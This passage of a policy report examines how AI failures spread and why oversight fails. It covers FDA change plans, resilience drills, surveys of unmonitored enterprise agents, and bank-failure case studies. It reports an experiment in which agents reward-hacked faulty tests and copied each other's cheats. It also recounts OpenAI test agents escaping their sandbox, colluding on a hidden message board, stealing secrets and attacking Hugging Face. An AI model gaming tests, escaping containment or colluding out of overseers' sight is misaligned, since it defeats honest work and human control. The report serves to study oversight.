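The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a version of this approach for medical devices. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the FDA again. It can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Congress wrote these plans into law in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. They are optional and available for every type of device.

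In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on plans for AI devices, officials explained the three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states whether the change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will apply to every device or only at some sites.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
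3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all of them, and the consequences for the rest of the device.

A plan should contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve performance, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and using the device for a particular group of patients within the population already covered. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

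The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases the system catches) and specificity (the share of unaffected cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model, finds that it processes images 20 per cent faster with equivalent accuracy, records the change and releases it. When the manufacturer later wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again because the plan does not mention doses.

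Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update to Fibresolve, IMVARIA's software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, its sensitivity and specificity could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version's, with allowance for chance. On the high-quality scans that matter most, the second version caught 23 of 40 cases, compared with 22 for the first, and correctly cleared 82 of 97 other patients, compared with 80. The update passed, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. When a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients in the full test, the software uses the first version.

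IMVARIA employees helped write the study, which tested both versions on the same 300 patients. If a company tests many updates on the same patients, it may gradually fit its device to them without improving results for anyone else. A 10-point margin could also let quality slip if the company compared each update only with the previous one, because small losses would add up. The FDA addresses this second problem by asking manufacturers to compare each changed version with the unmodified device.

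Few manufacturers used these plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, although the final guidance came out only that December. Other countries may follow, because RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans.

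A similar plan for the retailer's refund agents could allow a new model if it passed the same tests, had the same permissions and left the old version ready to take over. Connecting the agents to a supplier's agents would still need fresh approval. The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because users keep finding new jobs for them. A lung scanner has one purpose, and doctors can eventually check its answers against a diagnosis. The FDA has yet to settle how to regulate devices based on generative AI, and in August it asked the public how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

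### Fallbacks, backups and drills

When a system fails, people need a way to carry on without it. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Electricity workers drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they still knew how to use them.

That kind of fallback may become rarer. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They also point out that AI helps to run electricity, water and communications networks and cannot work without them. A backup control system for the grid is therefore little use if it runs in a data centre that needs the grid. They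 want operators to build in resilience now, before changes become too expensive. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

Backups can fail together too. In 2017, the shipping company Maersk kept copies of the directory that controlled access to its network on around 150 servers. Each copy was meant to serve as a backup for the others, but the NotPetya malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network. A backup should therefore be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original, and somebody should regularly restore a system from it to check that it works.

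Suppose the retailer's refund agents are shut down for eight hours. Twenty employees take over, each approving 30 refunds an hour, so they handle 600 an hour instead of the usual 6,000. They need to know beforehand which customers to help first. By the time the agents restart, 43,200 refunds are waiting. The automatic limit of 6,400 refunds an hour leaves room for only 400 beyond normal demand, so clearing the backlog would take four and a half days. Raising the limits to allow 12,000 an hour would cut this to about seven hours, but it would also weaken the protection just after a repair, when another fault is quite likely. The recovery plan should specify who may raise the limits, by how much and for how long.

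A drill is the best way to discover a conflict like this before a real failure. British regulators require banks to decide how long customers could tolerate losing each important service. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. A good drill removes something the staff expect to have, such as the one engineer who understands the system or the messaging service they would use to organise the response.

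The Bank of England has also raised the idea that one bank could take over another's core functions. Part of what this would need already exists in the United States, where members of an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor save a protected copy of customers' account data every night in a standard format. A bank with 20 per cent spare capacity could not replace a rival of its own size, but it might be able to handle the rival's wage payments and cash withdrawals. The two banks would have to agree on access, liability and payment beforehand, and the plan would fail if both depended on the same faulty model.

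Governments need to prepare as well. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. Such powers would be too slow to stop an hour-long cascade, but they could help in the days afterwards, for example by letting ministers direct scarce fuel or repair crews to hospitals.

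Households can absorb some of the shock too. In 2025 the European Commission asked people to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, as De Backer (2026) describes in *Resilience without limits*. De Backer objects that talk of resilience lets a society discuss loss without saying what it will lose. The British rules for banks partly address this objection, because a bank that names its important services and the longest acceptable interruption also shows which services can wait.

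### Mistakes that nobody can afford

Resilience is a poor strategy when the harm is permanent. A retailer can cancel a refund it has not yet paid, but a hospital cannot reverse a fatal dose, and nobody can make published medical records private again. Supporters of resilience can accept this, as Wildavsky did when he allowed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. They would then strictly prevent a short list of irreversible harms and plan to recover from everything else. But the list has to be drawn up in advance, and a cascade may make a reversible fault irreversible by reaching a system that nobody expected it to reach.

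Learning from mistakes also requires that people survive them and that there are enough to learn from. If a certain kind of disaster happens once in 20 years on average, about 78 per cent of five-year reviews will find none. The rule meant to prevent it will then look unnecessary, and companies will have a tempting argument for relaxing it.

Regulators can partly make up for the shortage of past disasters by studying near misses and imagined cases. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have to decide who would be harmed, how badly and who would pay. The prices would still be guesses, since there are few past cases to check them against, but pricing a disaster will reveal gaps that a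 general warning would not.

### Whether rules can keep up

Adaptive rules may still adapt too slowly. The FDA proposed change plans in 2019 and issued final guidance on them in December 2024. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of authorised AI devices rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Politics also slows revision. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) notes that rules are hard to agree on and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes. Governments may also weaken or delay a rule when they revise it, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI.

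Supporters reply that the FDA had to create its system only once. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can now release an update as soon as the update passes its tests, without waiting for the regulator each time. This works only for changes already described in the plan, and a new kind of device still has to wait.

Regulators can also avoid having to keep up with technology by regulating results. If a rule forbids a bank from interrupting card payments for more than two hours, it applies whether the cause is a clerk, a current AI model or a future one. Such a rule seldom needs revision, because customers' needs change much more slowly than AI does. However, the bank must work out how to comply, and the regulator may not learn that it chose badly until payments stop.

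## How fast and how hidden AI failures have been so far

The five views first disagree about whether fast, opaque AI failures are already common or still rare. If such failures are common, the case for automatic stops and looser connections strengthens most, because both can limit a failure that nobody yet understands. The case for prior review also strengthens, at least where harm would spread too fast for any stop to contain it. If such failures are rare, most companies can rely on ordinary review, incident reports and rules that regulators revise every few years. They can also avoid paying for buffers and spare suppliers, except where even one cascade would be intolerable.

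A failure can be fast or hidden without being both. Slow, hidden failures strengthen the case for monitoring and audits, while automatic stops suit fast, visible ones. Resilience measures such as backups and practised staff help in every case. So far, there is much better evidence that AI failures are hard to see than that they spread fast.

### Contagious cheating

The most detailed evidence on spread comes from a Harvard Business School study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which ran 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and predictions of each were recorded before it began. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

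Each programming problem given to the agents deliberately included a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it. Deliberately writing code that gave the wrong answer was cheating, and a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

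When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even though one of those tests was faulty. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that did not read it.

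Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The 94 per cent figure is only for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. The comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams that already had a cheater may have been working on problems that made cheating easy.

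Later experiments avoided this difficulty by planting a record of one accepted cheat. This raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company's choice of model may therefore matter as much as how it connects its agents.

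Rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

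Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When the team's chat contained a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent. Restarting agents with a clean memory might therefore contain much of the problem.

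### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, but no verdicts on it. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, and the rest in 2 per cent. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12 per cent.

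Copying does not explain all of this. The first cheaters made up 11 per cent of the roughly 190 live agents in a network, or about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them could not have seen it. Some may have been responding to failure instead. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The task mattered even more, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

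The study is good evidence that tests of single agents can miss a fault that spreads in a group. It is poor evidence of how fast such a fault spreads, because the networks advanced in rounds. The share of cheaters grew by about 40 per cent a round, which would be alarming if a round took a minute but manageable if it took a day.

Real firms also differ from these networks in ways that could lower or raise the risk. Their agents seldom all work on the same problem, so a copied trick would rarely work as well, and people read at least some of the output. But company agents may share a memory for months, and many can do far more than submit code. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results cannot show how often one arises on its own in a real firm.

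The cheats were hard to see only when the check was limited to test results. The AI reviewer, which read the code, caught 171 of 172. How visible such a failure is in a company therefore depends heavily on whether anyone looks beyond the test results.

### Agents that nobody is watching

Many companies apparently have AI agents they don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of organisations were confident they could see their agents, although 82 per cent had found unknown ones in the past year. At least half must therefore have been confident despite having found an unknown agent. Some may have had good reason, since finding one can mean that a search worked. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey of 418 professionals and helped to write the questions.

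A survey for another vendor, Cequence Security, found a similar gap between confidence and practice. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 94 per cent of 202 technology and security leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7 per cent restricted agents to that minimum, and 47 per cent had no reliable list of their agents. About a third could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action automatically within minutes, while 54.5 per cent needed hours and manual work.

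The accounting and consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 65 per cent said they could halt an AI agent or revoke its access immediately, but only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery covering most or all of their agents.

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and security and got a less confident answer. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour. Perhaps people who work more closely with the controls know more about their faults. ISACA sells training in AI auditing and EY sells advice, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

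Other surveys differ on the details but also find large gaps. Okta, which sells identity software, found in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) survey that only 47 per cent of security chiefs were confident they could identify all their agents. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) reports on a survey paid for by the vendor Gravitee, in which executives estimated that 47 per cent of agents lacked active monitoring or security. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which AvePoint commissioned, found that 21.1 per cent of organisations could not account for unapproved agent activity.

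The surveys are much less useful for counting failures. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) and a survey of 235 security chiefs that Dataconomy covered are at opposite ends of the range.

| Survey | Company behind it | What respondents had experienced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataconomy | Saviynt | A security incident or near miss involving AI | 33% |
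| Mascellino | Cequence Security | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | An incident involving an AI agent | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | A disruptive incident involving an agent | 98% |
| EconoTimes | EY | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. An "agent problem" could be a badly worded email or a deleted database, and EY did not ask how serious the problems were. The gaps between confidence and practice are more informative, because the same people answered both questions. But most of the companies that ran these surveys sell a remedy for the problem they measured, so their figures are rough. The surveys also show how slowly companies respond, but not how fast agents fail.

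### Signs that harm arrives slowly

Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to slow AI's effects, and some companies are holding back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of organisations with autonomous agents, run by the technology news site VentureBeat. The share that let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. That is a large drop for one month, and it may partly reflect who answered.

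Companies in the survey for Cequence had ended or indefinitely paused some 30 per cent of their agent pilots. Only 13 per cent of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey ran fully autonomous agents. Disappointing returns may also discourage haste. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that only 22 per cent of the people in ISACA's poll thought the return on AI had met or exceeded expectations.

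Fewer autonomous agents mean fewer chances for a cascade, but this limits the risk only partly. In EY's survey, 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21 per cent let them start financial transactions. An abandoned pilot can also leave behind agents with working passwords and access to live systems, a risk that develops slowly and is hard to see.

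Many of the best-documented AI harms have been local or gradual. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, and Unity's algorithm gradually worsened because of poor data. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes a similar build-up in the British government. In 2023 the Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, but staff had already been doing so for months. Each leak took seconds, but the harm built up gradually through routine use. The Knight Capital failure and the CrowdStrike outage were very fast, but conventional software caused both.

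No AI-driven market collapse is on record as of early December 2026, but that is only partly reassuring. If collapses happen at random, the statistical rule for trials without a failure applies here too, and three years without a collapse would be consistent with a rate of almost one a year. Breeden found that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, so agents have also had few opportunities to cause a collapse.

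### How specialists rank the risks

Experts do not rank cascades highest either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Its 272 participants assessed 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

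The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks, the category that includes cascading failures, were not among these five, or among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern.

This ranking is only weak evidence that cascades are unimportant. The first and fifth risks scored 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, so small differences in opinion could reorder the list. The multi-agent category also includes conflict and collusion between agents, so nobody rated cascades separately. Experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

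The study also measured the severity of risks but not their speed or visibility, even though a cyberattack can take minutes and power may take many years to become concentrated. In the experts' comments, one expected many narrow agents to cause "smaller-scale misalignments" with real economic and social costs. Another feared that with 100 or 200 agents linked together, "no one would know what was going on".

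The experts may have overestimated the dangers, because some had volunteered for the study and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. But they answered before the breakouts of 2026, and might have been more worried about agents if they had answered afterward.

### A biased record

Incident databases include a failure only if somebody notices it and somebody publishes it, so fast, opaque failures are especially likely to go uncounted. A company may find a corrupted database the next morning, restore it and blame an ordinary software fault without learning that an agent caused the damage. Seven organisations in the survey for Cequence said that they most often first heard of an agent's unauthorised behaviour from a customer or partner, so they might never have discovered failures that no outsider noticed.

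Dramatic failures attract far more attention than others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, on the attack on Hugging Face, has 12 reports, including articles from several leading newspapers. A related entry, on OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites in 53 instances, has three reports. Heavy coverage makes dramatic failures seem typical, but counting entries can make them seem less important than they are. A chatbot that misleads one customer and a cascade that stops 10,000 systems may each add one entry, so cascades could look rare even if they caused most of the harm.

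The incident records also contain too little detail to measure speed. AI Incident Database editors inferred the date of the Hugging Face attack from the company's description of a weekend intrusion, while their notes put the agents' first escape earlier in July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* covers the same case, with an AI-generated summary and explanation based on news coverage. Its labels include the industry and the type of harm, but neither entry has a standard field for how long the attack went undetected or how many systems it reached.

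Comparing two incident databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one lists 200 incidents and the other 150, with 60 in both. The second contains 30 per cent of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. Together the databases list 290, so 210 are in neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the databases are compiled independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, famous cases will appear in both and hidden ones in neither, so the true total would be higher than 500.

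### What to measure

Security teams already use two relevant measures, which Salahuddin and colleagues mention: the mean time to detect an incident and the mean time to respond. Averages can mislead, however. If a company detects four failures in five minutes each and a fifth after ten days, its mean time to detect is two days, although the typical failure took five minutes. The company should publish the whole range. For each serious failure, it would need to record:

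- the time from onset to detection, and from detection to containment
- the number of systems and organisations reached, and how the failure got to each
- the share of the total harm that had occurred before anyone noticed
- how many actions its agents took over the same period, without which nobody can calculate a failure rate.

Knowing how long failures took to detect, and how much of the harm came before detection, would do the most to settle the dispute. If most of the harm usually came before anyone noticed, and within minutes or hours, failures would normally be fast and hard to see. If it built up unnoticed over months, better audits would matter more than automatic stops. If most of it came after detection, as it probably did at Knight Capital, companies would gain most from quicker decisions and shutdowns.

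Companies can study this without waiting for real failures by planting harmless errors in their AI agents' work and recording how many their staff catch, how soon, and how many other agents each error reaches. Suppose that in one month staff find 40 of 100 planted errors and also find 60 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, staff found about 40% of them, so there were about 150 real errors and about 90 went unnoticed. The true number of unnoticed errors is probably higher, because a company can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

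## Whether reviewers lacked time or failed to act on warnings

The second dispute is about why people overseeing a risky system fail to stop a disaster. If they lacked time, the best remedies are automatic stops and checks before release, because neither depends on a quick human decision. If they had warnings but did not act on them, they would have ignored a faster alarm too. The remedy would then have to address who has the authority to stop the system and what they stand to lose by using it.

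A warning is useful only if somebody sees it, understands it and escalates it to a person who has the power to act and does so. Knight Capital's staff never read the 97 emails that could have alerted them. In three cases with fuller records (an escape by AI agents and two bank failures), the delay came after people had seen the warnings.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability, and OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards on its public products. An internal research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

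| Date | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes on a shared internal service, which becomes a message board | Nobody, as far as the company has disclosed |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team sees signs of this and of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
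| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security case | Security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | Security leaders, who still do not know about the board |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody, as far as the company has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as the company has disclosed |
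| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | Staff learn of the attack but not of their own agents' role |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | The security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly | Everyone |

About 54 days passed between the team's sighting in late May and the first shutdowns on 19 July. The last alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Although the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems in those five and a half hours, including credentials for its monitoring tool, that delay was less than half a per cent of the 54 days.

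According to the technical report, much of the delay came after staff had noticed signs of the problem. One team had seen some of the agents' activity in May, and the on-call staff had connected the June alert to the message board, but neither discovery reached the leaders who handled the July outage. Early accounts had suggested instead that staff missed the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff had failed for weeks to notice the agents colluding to cheat.

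Those leaders acted quickly. Within a day of opening the case, OpenAI had taken the shared service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and begun fixing the weaknesses it had found. Rebuilding the service also happened to clear the message board. While making these repairs, the security team did not understand that agents in separate tests were working together. The agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

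The break-in was slow enough for people to interrupt. About eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the first commands that agents ran on its servers. The agents copied private code about 33 hours after that. An on-call engineer could have stopped the tests in that time, but no one received an alert to do so.

The attack also spread from agent to agent, in a cascade that took days rather than minutes to build. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and after one agent found a way to obtain data, hundreds were using it within hours. The two firms concluded that most already had answers to their test questions and were trying to learn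 how to fool the automatic scorer.

OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes them hard for staff to monitor, according to Reuters' sources cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. That may explain why nobody saw the break-in, but not why staff let the run continue on 27 June after looking into the activity. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary from the same day, uses "should" instead of "could" and adds that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

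Most of the evidence on who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR (2026) focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's investigation. Accounts also differ on when and how OpenAI discovered the evidence. Security Affairs' *Reuters* reports that staff found it in their logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI dates the discovery to 20 July, after its own alert, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials they had found.

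Another incident suggests that this was not the only failure to pass on bad news. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. Employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

### Sixteen months at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have legal powers and years of practice at issuing written warnings, so their failures show whether formal procedures solve the problem. Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest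 rates rose in 2022.

The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, had seen many of the weaknesses. In November 2021 it issued six findings (formal notices of problems to fix) on the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand. Staff considered the problems fundamental but left the liquidity rating at satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* explains that staff wondered whether they could reasonably change a rating the bank had received only that July.

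Supervisors also considered downgrading the bank's governance that November. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, officials in Washington let the team postpone the bank's 2021 rating to gather enough support for a downgrade. Supervisors issued three urgent findings on 31 May 2022 and made the first downgrade in August. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to address its problems, but never delivered it. The surviving draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day California closed the bank.

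Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two days. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion ($42 billion according to the American Action Forum), and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. Depositors withdrew money more than 30 times as fast as they did from Washington Mutual, which lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days when it failed in 2008.

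A supervisor who noticed the danger on the morning of 9 March could have done very little, but the liquidity findings were already 16 months old. Fed staff said they were slow to escalate partly because they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Local supervisors also usually sought Washington's agreement before changing a rating, and they needed its approval for enforcement action against a bank of this size.

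The supervisors were also understaffed for part of the period. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, even as the bank grew rapidly. But the Fed expanded the team from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, and the long delays over the downgrade and the agreement came after that. The extra staff helped to find problems but did not make it easier to act on them.

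Others dispute that the warnings were good enough to act on. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), supervisors neither ranked their findings nor focused them properly on the risks that destroyed the bank. The open findings partly support this. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. Thirteen of those 31 concerned computer systems and data, while only seven dealt directly with liquidity or interest rates. A bank with that many open findings may well address the wrong ones first. Still, the liquidity findings described the danger fairly well, and the same testimony criticises supervisors for not enforcing liquidity rules they knew the bank was breaking.

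### Credit Suisse and the limits of a warning

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, both warned Credit Suisse and took action against it. According to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them on high-risk or critical matters. It also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards, required it to hold extra capital and restricted some of its business. By 2022, FINMA was meeting the bank's leaders several times a month, and sometimes several times a week.

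None of this repaired the bank, and clients withdrew money very rapidly as confidence fell. In March 2023 the authorities arranged its sale to UBS, a rival, to prevent insolvency. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's leaders, who it said had "defied numerous interventions by FINMA" (Swiss Parliament, 2024). It did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

FINMA believes it lacked the right powers. FINMA (2024) asks for the ability to impose fines, intervene earlier and speak more openly about its work, and for rules that make senior bankers personally responsible. Those requests are reasonable, but FINMA also weakened its own warnings, because a bank can more easily ignore a critical letter when the same authority lets it report healthy capital. Swissinfo reports that the inquiry criticized FINMA for granting capital relief that had helped the bank to "maintain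 the guise of sufficient capitalization until the end".

### Where the time went

| | OpenAI | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen** | Late May 2026 | Liquidity problems by November 2021 | Years before the collapse |
| **Understood** | Only in part until 20 July | Only in part, since the liquidity rating stayed satisfactory | Largely, with 113 demands on high-risk or critical matters |
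| **Escalated** | To on-call staff on 27 June, but not to security leaders | Slowly, with the first downgrade in August 2022 | Repeatedly, up to the bank's board |
| **Acted on** | Partly on 5 July, then from 19 July | Too late, with the agreement never delivered | Often, but without lasting effect |
| **Final fast phase** | About two days | About two days | Days in March 2023 |
| **Main delay** | Connecting what different staff knew | Agreeing to act | Making the bank comply |

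In each of these cases, the first warning came early enough for a person to use it. But the cases are not a fair sample. Investigators can reconstruct a neglected warning only if somebody recorded it, so failures that gave no warning would be hard to include in this kind of table, as would the many cases in which someone heeded a warning and nothing went wrong. The comparison shows that warnings can go unused for a long time, but not how often this happens.

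The main delay also had a different cause in each case, so no single remedy would have worked for all three. Clearer channels between OpenAI's teams might have shown security leaders what their colleagues had seen, but better communication would have done little for FINMA, whose concerns had already reached Credit Suisse's board.

### Judging warnings after the event

Hindsight can make a weak warning look clear. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those told the outcome considered it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review with the benefit of hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

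Suppose a laboratory's staff report 200 unusual events a year, and one of them precedes a serious incident. Investigators who work backwards from the incident find that event, and it looks like an obvious warning, although it was only one of 200 that year. To judge how clearly the May sighting at OpenAI should have stood out, an outsider would need to know how many similar sightings came to nothing.

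A fairer test is how seriously people took the warning at the time. The Fed marked its three findings of May 2022 for immediate attention, and FINMA graded its demands during its reviews, before the collapse, so hindsight cannot have inflated those grades. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's inspector general, also found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

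The same test gives a mixed result for OpenAI. The team that saw the first signs in May can fairly argue that they are clear only in hindsight, since few people had seen anything like them. That defence is weaker for the responders on 27 June, who knew that agents were using an unapproved channel to move around the network. By 5 July, investigators had found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of a shared service, which is serious in any company. Restarting the tests two days later, before anyone understood what the agents had been doing, is the hardest decision to excuse.

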